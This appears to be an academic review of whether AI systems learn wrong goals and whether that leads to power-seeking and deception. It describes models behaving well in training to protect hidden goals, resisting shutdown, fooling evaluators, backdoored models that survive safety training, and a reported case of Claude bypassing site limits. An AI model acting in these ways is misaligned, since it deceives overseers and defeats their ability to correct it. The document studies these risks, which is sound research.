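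Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, points out that a system with a wrong target may often have a capability failure too. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. It might be competent at detecting rulers, but it would be bad at detecting cancer on more varied photographs. Hadshar infers that in such cases developers are unlikely to deploy systems with very wrong targets, because the systems would visibly fail at their job. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on developers having test photographs in which a ruler's presence doesn't predict malignancy. They could also have used such photographs to train the classifier better.

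### When skill makes the outcome worse

Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent provides the clearest measurement of the difference between a wrong target and a breakdown. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, but no reward specifically for following its partner. In training, the partner sometimes left partway through, so the agent also had to remember the order of the spheres.

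The test paired the agent with several kinds of partner, each of which stayed throughout. Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds in worlds with five target locations. With the anti-expert, the agent's total reward was well below zero, while an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

The agent did worse than random because of its skill. An agent wandering at random among obstacles presumably reaches few spheres, so it seldom incurs the penalty, whereas this one reliably reached wrong spheres. A rule such as "find the partner and move towards it" would produce the same losses. Training included an extra task, predicting the partner's relative position, so the network may well have encoded where the partner was. But the rule would need that information too, so encoding it doesn't show that the network represented following as a goal.

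In another experiment, the agent's growing competence caused the distribution shift. The agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down on a grid with at most ten trees. When some were missing, a new tree could appear at each step with a probability that depended on n, the number left:

probability of a new tree = 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

The chance of a new tree appearing at each step is about 0.22 with five trees and 0.09 with one. With no trees left, the experimenters set it to one in a million, so a new tree would take a million steps to appear on average. The agent kept learning as it acted, with no separate test phase. At first it moved at random, rarely chopped anything, and usually had ten trees around it. As it improved, its reward rose. It then cleared the grid in most copies of the game and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.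 In versions where no new tree could appear on an empty grid, the trees never came back.

Shah and colleagues interpret the agent as pursuing "chop trees as fast as possible" or something close to it, when the intended goal was to chop sustainably. One could also say that the agent lacked a capability, because it hadn't yet learned how trees grow back. The forest disappears under either description, whereas an agent that had never learned to chop would have left it standing.

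Pursuing the wrong goal competently can also be less bad than breaking down. CoinRun never deducts points, so no agent can score below zero. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored about the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it was hitting coins by accident on its way to the end of the level. It still did better than an agent that froze at the start. A delivery robot that leaves a parcel with the dentist does less harm than one that loses control and hits somebody.

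Pursuing a wrong target is therefore not always worse than breaking down. The premise is plausible when people have something to lose that a broken system would be unlikely to take. Stealing money from a bank's computers, for example, requires a long series of correct steps, and a system that acts at random won't complete them. Shah and colleagues make a similarly limited claim when they write that coherent behaviour *can* have a higher impact than random behaviour.

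### Pursuing a proxy without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identified general conditions under which pursuing an incomplete goal must eventually do harm. They describe a state of the world by all the attributes a person cares about, and the person's utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy to the highest value the world allows, or indefinitely if there is no limit.

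They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the world would not have reached its final state.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue and, with more effort, engagement quality, so they include these two in the proxy.

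Suppose, for example, that no attribute can go below 0, and that the site starts with revenue and quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each. Utility is about 17.6. If the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, utility rises to 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at 0. The proxy has risen from 4 to 14.1, but utility has fallen to 14.1, so a system that broke down at once and left the site unchanged would have done better.

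The main theorem gives conditions under which the robot will eventually push utility down to any given level or below, however low. This holds for any incomplete proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The compactness condition is also necessary for such a guarantee.

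A small example shows how the lower limit matters. Suppose two attributes, x and y, can sum to at most 0, and utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each further increase in x or y adds less than the one before. Both start at 0, which gives a utility of −2. The robot's proxy is x alone. If y can't fall below −5, the robot ends with x at 5 and y at −5, and utility is about −148. If y can fall to −10, utility ends at about −22,000.

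The proxy in this model omits something entirely, whereas *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that slightly rewards a means to an end. In its main example, an agent can pass through a useful intermediate state to reach a final goal worth a large reward M, after which it spends a very long time back in an ordinary state. The proxy differs from the true reward only by also giving M/20 for being in the intermediate state. If a full round trip took 1,000 steps, an agent that kept reaching the final goal would average about M/1,000 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns M/20 at every step, so the policy that maximizes the proxy never goes on to the final goal.

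### Do these results need a goal inside the robot?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box. The person knows nothing about its behaviour except that it will increase the proxy, and the main theorem holds whatever algorithm the robot uses. If revenue were the only attribute in the proxy, a simple script could satisfy the assumptions, for example by giving advertisements one more slot on the page every hour until revenue could rise no further. The script would drive out everything else without representing revenue as a goal or comparing plans. The theorem therefore requires only behavioural separability, meaning that the robot can be fully competent at raising the proxy while utility falls.

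The argument assumes an extreme form of competence. In a complicated world, few fixed rules would bring a proxy near its maximum, so a system that managed this would probably have to plan. The theorem also doesn't cover many wrong goals, because they don't involve a quantity that the system could keep increasing at the expense of everything else. The delivery robot has finished its task once the parcel is with the dentist, and the CoinRun agent has nowhere to go after it reaches the wall.

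The model was also built for misspecification, a different failure in which a person gives the robot an incomplete objective. The mathematics doesn't depend on where the proxy came from, so it would apply equally to a target that a network had learned despite correct feedback. But one would have to show that the learned target had the required form, and evidence that a network has learned to go right, or to follow a partner, doesn't show that.

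Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the harm. If the robot keeps every attribute outside the proxy constant, and the proxy scores the remaining attributes as the person would, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard to arrange when nobody can list the attributes to keep constant. Alternatively, people can watch what happens and change the proxy or switch the robot off. On the website, they could stop the system when utility reached 20. Regular updates to the proxy guarantee an improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't hinder them from changing the proxy. The prediction of unlimited loss thus assumes that people don't intervene, which is why its proponents add the claim that the system will gain power or hide its aims.

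### Harm without a known goal

Hadshar examined the empirical evidence in 2023, using published work and interviews with six AI researchers, and found it weak. All the examples of goal misgeneralization in the review were demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and test, and Hadshar found no evidence of real-world harm from goal misgeneralization. Researchers could observe the systems' behavior but could not establish what goal, if any, the systems had learned, so the examples conclusively showed only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization.

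Hadshar suggests several reasons why the evidence might be weak. The systems of the time may not have been goal-directed or capable enough of abstract reasoning to show the phenomenon clearly. Researchers may also have needed better tools for looking inside networks. Or the distinction between behavioural and "actual" goal misgeneralization may be misplaced, because a sufficiently capable system that behaved in these ways would be functionally misaligned, whatever its internal representations.

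This last suggestion seems right for the three premises about training, competence and harm, since none of them becomes false if the system turns out to be a bundle of rules. Knowing the internals could still help people predict the system's behaviour, because a rule for following partners and a plan to reach some outcome may lead to different actions in untested situations. But people can often judge the harm before they know whether the system has a rule or a plan. For example, Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic judged the impact of Claude's unintended actions on real websites to be minimal, while its view that a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police was example content rather than an attempt to deceive remained open to revision.

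## Do arguments about power-seeking and deception need a represented goal?

The fourth premise of the argument for danger is that a system with a wrong target will gain power or hide its aims. A script that keeps adding advertisements to a web page can do a lot of damage, but nobody expects it to copy itself to another computer or to behave well only while its owner is watching. People who predict this behavior from advanced AI usually assume that the system has more than a habit of competently doing the wrong thing.

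Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make this assumption explicit in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They start from the behavioural account of goal misgeneralization and add their own definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The favoured outcomes are the policy's goals.

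Their clearest example is PlaNet, a 2018 agent with three learned models. One estimates the current state of the environment from the agent's observations, another predicts the state that an action will lead to, and the third predicts the reward in a given state. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and uses the totals to refine its plan. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of some desirable outcome, that outcome counts as a represented goal. The reward model is then the identifiable part of the system that sets the goal, and replacing it ought to redirect the agent without harming its predictions of what its actions will lead to.

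Most networks have no such labelled parts. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, the designers don't build in a model of the environment, but the network could still learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations. To cover this case too, Ngo and colleagues define goals by how a system chooses its behaviour rather than by its architecture. They considered requiring an explicit function that scores outcomes, which would be closer to the definition of a mesa-optimizer, but found it hard to specify what would qualify. They left open how far existing model-free networks plan in this way. Their argument requires only that such planning become much more common, which they expect because it makes good use of limited data and helps with long tasks.

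The added definition matters when a system meets an obstacle or an opportunity that was absent from training. Suppose the delivery robot finds the red door locked. A robot that only follows learned rules will do whatever those rules give for a closed door, such as pushing it. A robot that selects actions by predicting outcomes may fetch a key, even though training never rewarded fetching keys, because it predicts that this plan ends at the red door. The two robots could behave identically as long as every door is unlocked. Arguments about power-seeking and deception mostly concern actions like fetching the key.

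### From a wrong goal to power and deception

Ngo and colleagues are most concerned about *broadly scoped* goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, to many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations. Their example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. They think this suggests it had learned some representation of obedience that worked across languages. "Follow instructions" may also be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", in which case a bias towards simplicity would favour the broader goal. They add an argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an agent maximizing its chance of success has no natural stopping point, because even when it is nearly certain that it has succeeded, it can make larger plans to raise the probability slightly.

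Learned rules can be broad in some of these ways. A rule for responding to instructions will work in French if the network recognises French instructions, and Barnett's lander would steer towards red ground on any planet. The French result is therefore evidence about what triggers the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model was predicting outcomes. Rules are less likely to cover long spans of time. The lander never accepts a worse position now to get a better landing later, and a system of rules would make that trade only if training had rewarded similar ones.

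The argument that an agent with broad goals would seek power relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that some subgoals are useful for achieving almost any final goal. A robot fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, but only until it delivers the coffee. An agent whose goal extends over decades would have a lasting reason to survive, acquire resources, influence people and stop anyone from changing its goals.

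This step fails for a system that only follows learned rules. Being switched off would stop the lander from reaching red ground, but that fact does not affect how the lander sets its thrusters. An action's usefulness affects behaviour only if the system predicts that the action will help bring about an outcome and chooses it for that reason. Carlsmith (2022) limits the claim in much the same way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where he expects incentives towards power-seeking to show, by default, in systems that plan with strategic awareness in pursuit of problematic objectives.

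Deception during training requires more than a broadly scoped wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues suppose that the policy also has *situational awareness*, meaning that it can use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including how people train it. Such a policy could recognise that earning high reward would make people more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it, and would make training less likely to change its goals, because training reinforces whatever produced the reward. *Deceptive alignment* means behaving well mainly for reasons like these.

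A calculation shows why the time horizon matters. Suppose the policy's own goal gives it 1 point for each action its trainers don't want. Training lasts 100 steps and removes the goal after 10 unwanted actions. Deployment lasts 10,000 steps. If the policy considers only the next step, it takes an unwanted action every time and loses the goal after earning 10 points. If it considers the whole period, it behaves well for the 100 training steps, keeps the goal and then earns 10,000 points in deployment.

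The patient policy needs a goal that persists while the policy acts against it, a prediction of how training will change the policy, and a preference for later gains over immediate ones. A learned rule for taking the unwanted action has none of these, so it cannot stay inactive during training to avoid being weakened. If the rule operates during training, training weakens it.

### An argument from counting

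Some arguments for power-seeking assume much less about a system's internals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and gives conditions under which, for most reward functions, the optimal policy keeps its options open. Because trained agents are seldom optimal, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property called *retargetability*.

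Their introductory example uses Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent picks the outcome with the highest value, and the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
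| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The agent survives in four of the six cases and chooses death in the other two. Swapping the value of death with that of either the cherry or the apple turns each death case into a survival case. These swaps produce four different survival cases, so survival must be at least twice as common as death.

The general definition concerns any process that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and ends in an outcome from set A or set B with certain probabilities. The process is retargetable from A to B with multiplicity n if there are n ways of rearranging the settings that meet three conditions:

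- Whenever the process favours A, each of the n rearrangements makes it favour B.
- The rearranged settings are all ones that the process can take.
- Different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all the rearrangements of any given setting,

number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A

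In the Pac-Man example, A contains only death, B contains the cherry and the apple, and n is 2.

The definition of retargetability doesn't require a goal. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a process that takes a number from 1 to 6 and selects death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Another selects an outcome at random and ignores its setting. Both are retargetable from death to survival, but a process that always selects death is not.

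Showing that a training process is retargetable doesn't show that the policies it produces seek power. Suppose engineers train landers like Barnett's and can reward any one of five colours of ground, and each lander learns to steer towards the colour it was trained on. The black patch is inside a hangar, where a mechanic switches off any craft that lands. Four of the five rewards then produce a lander that stays out of the mechanic's reach, and swapping the reward for black with the reward for each other colour shows that the training process is retargetable with n equal to 4. But a lander trained on red avoids the hangar only because the ground there isn't red. If the mechanic walked over to the red patch, the lander would do nothing to get away.

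For the theorem to predict power-seeking, distant consequences must also affect what the retargetable process chooses. In Montezuma's Revenge, another game Turner and Tadepalli discuss, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the process responds to the values of immediate actions, most settings of those values will lead it to choose one of the other four, and the player will die. If it responds to the values of final outcomes, most settings will lead it down the ladder, because far more outcomes are possible for a player who is alive.

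Training can connect choices to distant consequences by trial and error, and the resulting policy may still be a set of rules. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing which items are rewarded can't retarget it to outcomes outside that room. They think Go-Explore, which explores far better, is probably retargetable. But trial and error can only teach rules for situations like those in training, so a policy will usually have to predict where a really new opportunity to gain power leads. Turner and Tadepalli rely on a similar idea when they speculate that a highly capable agent may optimize internally represented goals, and that different rewards would instil different goals.

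Developers also don't choose rewards at random, so a result about most settings may be weak evidence about the settings they use. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects more generally that theorems that rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or its environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. The paper finds some truth in that claim but argues that the claim is more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance of acquiring absolute or nearly absolute power.

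### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to apply the counting argument to the goals that training might produce. They assume that an agent learns a goal, described in Ngo's terms as internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, and simplify it to a reward function. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. In CoinRun, this set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects one member of the set at random.

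They then put the agent in a state it never visited in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training did not determine the rewards for unvisited states, so a goal stays compatible with training when those rewards are rearranged. They can therefore apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

Suppose the agent can shut down and collect a reward once, or enter one of three rooms and collect that room's reward at every step from then on. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so a room is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times its reward. Let the four rewards be 10, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. If shutting down gives 10, it beats the best room, which is worth 2 × 3 = 6. In every other arrangement, the room with reward 10 is worth 20, so the agent enters it. The agent avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 arrangements. If each step instead counts 90% as much as the one before, a room is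 worth ten times its reward. The best room is then worth at least 30, so the agent never shuts down.

If a sufficiently patient agent can reach and keep returning to n states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that the environment is finite and that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state. It also assumes that the agent never reached the shutdown state in training, so the result does not cover an agent trained to shut down.

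Alex Turner, whose theorem they had used, objected in a forum discussion that the assumptions were unlikely to hold for real networks. Turner sees a reward function as a tool for adjusting a network during training, and sees no good reason to expect the network to represent such a function and maximize it. Turner also objected to the random choice of goal. In one experiment, a network learned to guide a mouse to cheese that was always in the top-right part of a maze. Most reward functions that fit this training record would send the mouse almost anywhere in a new maze. Turner had predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top right and look for cheese there, and the results fitted that prediction much better than a random choice of goal. Turner also expressed regret at spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking theorems.

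Another participant replied that a policy can be optimal for a reward function without storing it anywhere, just as objects conserve momentum without carrying a label stating it. Krakovna agreed that the result didn't depend on an explicitly stored reward function. She had meant "representation" broadly, and she was trying to predict power-seeking, not which goal a network would learn. Turner accepted that power-seeking followed from the assumptions but still thought the assumptions were unlikely.

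The proof seems to work without a represented goal. It requires only that the agent act optimally for some reward function in an environment it has never seen. But it is hard to see why rules learned elsewhere would make an agent do that. They might lead it to avoid shutdown, or they might lead it to the off switch. Planning towards a represented goal would explain why an agent kept pursuing one thing effectively in unfamiliar surroundings. A represented goal therefore matters to this argument mainly as a reason to believe its assumptions.

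### Does competence force a system to have a goal?

If any sufficiently capable system had to contain a represented goal, developers could not avoid the problem by training systems that only follow rules. The nearest theorem to this claim, by Richens and colleagues, concerns knowledge. They consider an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, where the probabilities of moving between states after a given action are fixed. The agent sees the whole state and receives a goal as an input, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

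An experimenter can extract a model from an agent by offering it either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose a robot presses a lift button, and the lift comes within a minute with some unknown probability p. The experimenter asks the robot to make 10 attempts and gives it two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and then have the lift come at most r times, or turn right first and then have the lift come more than r times. If p is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 arrivals is about 35%, and the chance of at most 7 is about 62%. A perfect robot therefore turns right when r is 6 and left when r is 7. From that switch, the experimenter can infer that p is between roughly 0.65 and 0.74 without looking inside the robot, and more attempts narrow the range.

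Repeating this for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment. Richens and colleagues prove a limit on its error:

|estimated p − true p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an optimal agent with p = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and at most 0.01 when n = 5,001. Longer goals can offset a high failure rate, so an agent that often fails at very long tasks must still have learned a lot about its surroundings. But an agent that is perfect only at goals it must achieve in the next step need not reveal any of these probabilities.

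In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simpler version of the method recovered fairly accurate models even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose their actions partly at random. The result for random choices requires a failure rate below one half. The paper also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

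This is evidence of knowledge but not of a learned goal, because the experimenter supplies every goal. Richens and colleagues contrast their method with planning, which finds a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a goal from a model and a policy. Their method doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent, which receives no goal as input and has shown competence at only one kind of task.

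The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan, either, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An enormous lookup table with a column for the goal could satisfy the assumptions, and the same questions would extract a model from it. The result does make one part of Ngo and colleagues' account more plausible, since a general agent will at least have the information it would need to predict outcomes, even if it doesn't choose its behaviour by predicting them.

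A more ambitious idea is that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of Hubinger's 2019 paper, raised this in a post the same year, and *Agent structure problem*, a web page on the idea's history, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Garrabrant suggested that the structure might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. A giant lookup table seems to be a counterexample, but Garrabrant answered that people might need something with agent-like structure to find such a table. The conjecture therefore allows the structure to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention.

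This makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for judging a trained network. One commenter brought up the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and asked whether the searching had happened in the wasp's evolution. Garrabrant wanted the definition to include evolution. Similarly, the search behind a network's behaviour might have happened entirely in training, and the network itself might be like the wasp. Garrabrant suspected, however, that evolution could not produce behaviour much more sophisticated than the wasp's without also producing something that does its own searching. This resembles Hubinger's view that dangerous competence probably needs optimization.

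*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) outlines how a theorem might go: run every possible policy in a large class of environments, discard those that perform badly, and ask how much agent structure the rest must have. The environments have to be varied, because a policy that always follows the left-hand wall can solve any maze without loops. Lookup tables would also perform well, so Altair proposes limiting the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, which means more than a billion rows for sequences of 30 observations, even if each observation is only a 0 or a 1. A shorter policy would have to compress the table, and Altair hopes that with long enough runs and high enough performance, the compressed version will look like an agent.

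Altair says that this is not yet even a conjecture, since most of the terms lack definitions, and would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof. Readers of Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) looked for physical counterexamples to a related claim about systems that steer distant parts of the world. One suggested a virus that steers a large population towards coughing without planning anything, but conceded that someone might say a planner must have built the virus. So there is currently no proof that competence requires a represented goal.

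### Resources, correction and deception

Gathering resources depends least on a represented goal. Ngo and colleagues note that many real tasks require resources, so training may consistently reinforce acquiring them. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box used up a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, but keys outnumbered boxes in the test, and the agent kept collecting keys even though it couldn't use most of them. A habit is enough to explain this. But a habit of collecting keys would not lead the agent to collect money or computing power if those became more useful. To switch to a new resource because of what it makes possible, the agent would have to predict the resource's effects and judge them against some target.

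A system can also resist correction by accident. The delivery robot has learned to steer round people, so it may steer round an engineer reaching for its off switch. This could be dangerous in a heavy machine, but the robot isn't trying to stay on, and the engineer can switch it off by radio. A system that responds to the radio switch by disabling its receiver, and then finds a way round the next method too, is harder to correct. Rules could produce one such response if training had rewarded it. But a system that keeps finding new responses to new methods is probably predicting what correction would prevent, and so is using something that works like a represented goal. To protect its goals from modification, it would also have to represent them as something that training can change.

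Whether deception needs a represented goal depends mostly on what one means by "deception". Ngo and colleagues describe a robotic claw trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The claw need not have represented what people believed, because the feedback rewarded the misleading position directly. A system can also learn to misbehave only when nobody is checking. Ngo and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily take planning, because the system only has to detect that different behaviour earns reward in different parts of its training. In one evolution experiment, simple digital organisms came to suppress an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards.

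In these cases, something rewarded the bad behaviour. The people misjudged the claw's position, and the organisms presumably gained from what they did between evaluations. Goal misgeneralization is supposed to happen when the feedback is correct. If correct feedback covers everything the system does in training, no reward teaches it a rule for misbehaving later, though such a rule could still arise by accident and might then last. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, using the date to tell the two apart. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. A check on the date and two rules would be enough to produce this behaviour. Because the misbehaviour was trained in deliberately, the experiment shows that it can persist but not that a model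 would develop it unprompted.

Deceptive alignment is meant to explain how deception could develop under correct feedback. This explanation needs a represented goal because, on this account, the policy behaves well mainly as a means to that goal.

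## Must the goal stay fixed while the capabilities improve?

The fifth premise of the argument for danger is that misgeneralization becomes a bigger problem as systems become more capable. Ngo and colleagues support it with the example of a planner like PlaNet, which learns separate models of the world and of the reward. If the world model is poor, many plans will fail, so improving it should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions only help the planner reach the wrong outcomes. Methods that normally improve generalization may then be useless or harmful.

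This case assumes that the reward model stays biased while the other model improves. To see how much depends on that, suppose a planner's plan succeeds with probability p. Success is worth +10 to people if the planner has the right goal and −10 if it has a wrong one, and a failed plan is worth 0. If training gives the planner the right goal with probability q, then:

expected value = p × (10q − 10(1 − q)) = 10p(2q − 1)

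In every row below, further training raises p from 0.6 to 0.95.

| Chance of the right goal (q) | Expected value before | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | −6 | −9.5 |
| Stays at 0.2 | −3.6 | −5.7 |
| Rises from 0.2 to 0.31 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | −3.6 | +5.7 |
| Stays at 0.8 | +3.6 | +5.7 |

More competence makes the outcome worse if the goal is wrong and never changes. The premise still holds if the goal improves a little during training, since the outcome still gets slightly worse if q rises only to 0.3. It fails if the same training makes the right goal much more likely, because more competence then makes the outcome better.

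The stakes affect how much improvement is enough for safety. If success at a wrong goal were worth −1,000 instead of −10, raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 would still improve the expected value, from about −479 to −182, but the expected value would not become positive until q passed 0.99.

The premise therefore requires something close to *independence under training*, meaning that further training makes a system more competent without making it much more likely to have the intended target. This claim is about the kinds of systems that training tends to produce, and it is weaker than the claim that each system contains a separate goal.

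Barnett's lander could keep the same goal while its capabilities improve, even though no part of it stores a goal. Engineers might replace its three thruster rules with three hundred, so that it copes with wind and tilt, and leave it steering by red ground. It would then reach the painted crater more reliably than before. A planner with a separate reward model, however, might not keep the same goal. If training includes a building where the matching door is blue, one delivery there could both teach the planner about the corridors and correct its reward model, since the two parts learn from the same experience.

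### What follows if the target doesn't improve

Several results show what happens when a flawed target stays the same while competence increases. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on a proxy reward and also tracked the true reward. Larger models got more proxy reward and less true reward. Longer training raised both at first, then lowered the true reward. Giving agents finer control over their actions left the proxy reward roughly constant while the true reward fell. Some of the changes were sudden, so a trend measured in weaker agents could have been misleading.

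*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proof. Unless specifying the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will cause a catastrophe. The same flawed proxy may still be useful to a weaker agent. However little information people can convey about what they want, some proxy lets an agent with limited enough capabilities improve on current performance.

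An objective can also have a flaw that isn't obvious. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) considers a car that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose one version predicts ordinary driving slightly better than another, with an average loss of 0.99 instead of 1.00. In a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 moments, however, its loss is 10 points higher. The hazard adds only 0.0001 to its overall average loss, which is still about 0.0099 lower than the other version's. Training would therefore select this version even if it were much more likely to crash.

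All three results concern misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization. They support Ngo and colleagues' conditional claim about a planner whose reward model stays biased. But they hold the flawed objective fixed from the start, so they cannot show that a wrong goal learned from correct feedback would stay wrong.

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's systematic error into its average deviation from the training objective and that objective's deviation from what people intended. They expect the first part to shrink towards zero as capability increases, and worry that the second will then dominate where people have specified the objective badly. If they are right, scaling should reduce goal misgeneralization and leave misspecification as the larger problem. But a model can match its training objective almost perfectly on familiar tasks and still depart from it after a distribution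 shift.

### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

The best-known argument that an AI system's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment is Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when a system starts to work well in fields far beyond its training, such as bioengineering, and its alignment fails to keep up. He uses "alignment" to mean the properties that made the system pursue what its developers wanted and let them correct it.

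Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them hunger and a sex drive, which helped them do so in the conditions of the time. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not make it their overriding goal. They went to the Moon, and they also invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Their capabilities had generalized much further than their alignment with the criterion that selected them.

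Soares's explanation is that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so systems with different histories should arrive at similar general capabilities. The goal a system uses them for is a "free parameter", and no comparable force pulls it towards what people want.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at unwanted goals. If the delivery robot wrongly believes that the lift is at the east end of the corridor, it will find a wall there and can correct its map, even after its developers have stopped training it. If it prefers red doors to matching ones, it will leave the parcel with the dentist, and nothing about the building will correct that preference. The dentist may complain, but the complaint will change the robot's target only if the robot already gives some weight to what people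 want.

Some of Soares's claims go beyond independence, because Soares expects growing capabilities to break alignment that previously worked. For example, a system trained to accept shutdown may come to recognise that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its other aims. If q fell from 0.9 to 0.2 while p rose from 0.6 to 0.95, the expected value in the earlier example would fall from +4.8 to −5.7. Like other arguments about resisting correction, but unlike the argument about feedback, this one depends on something like a represented goal.

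Ramana Kumar's *Will capabilities generalise more* collects nine arguments for Soares's claim and seven against it. One objection is that capabilities efficient enough to exist in practice may have "no obvious factorisation into goals and capabilities". This would undermine the idea that the goal is a free parameter, since there might be no general-purpose machinery that could take any goal. It would not undermine Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that the world correct incompetent behaviour more reliably than unwanted behaviour.

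Kumar also lists the objection that training corrects alignment too, because developers train models on data about people's preferences. A commenter answered that only the loss function (the score that training is designed to reduce) provides this correction, and that it doesn't capture what people really want. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct by definition, but broader training can correct the model's goal only if it includes situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

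Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that misgeneralization becomes less likely and more limited in range as systems become more capable and encounter more varied environments, much as it does in humans. A small agent trained in a game may collect keys and ignore the chests they open, but a language model trained on text about nearly everything can explain why that would be a mistake. When Thorstad suggested the strategy to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it rejected the idea as inefficient.

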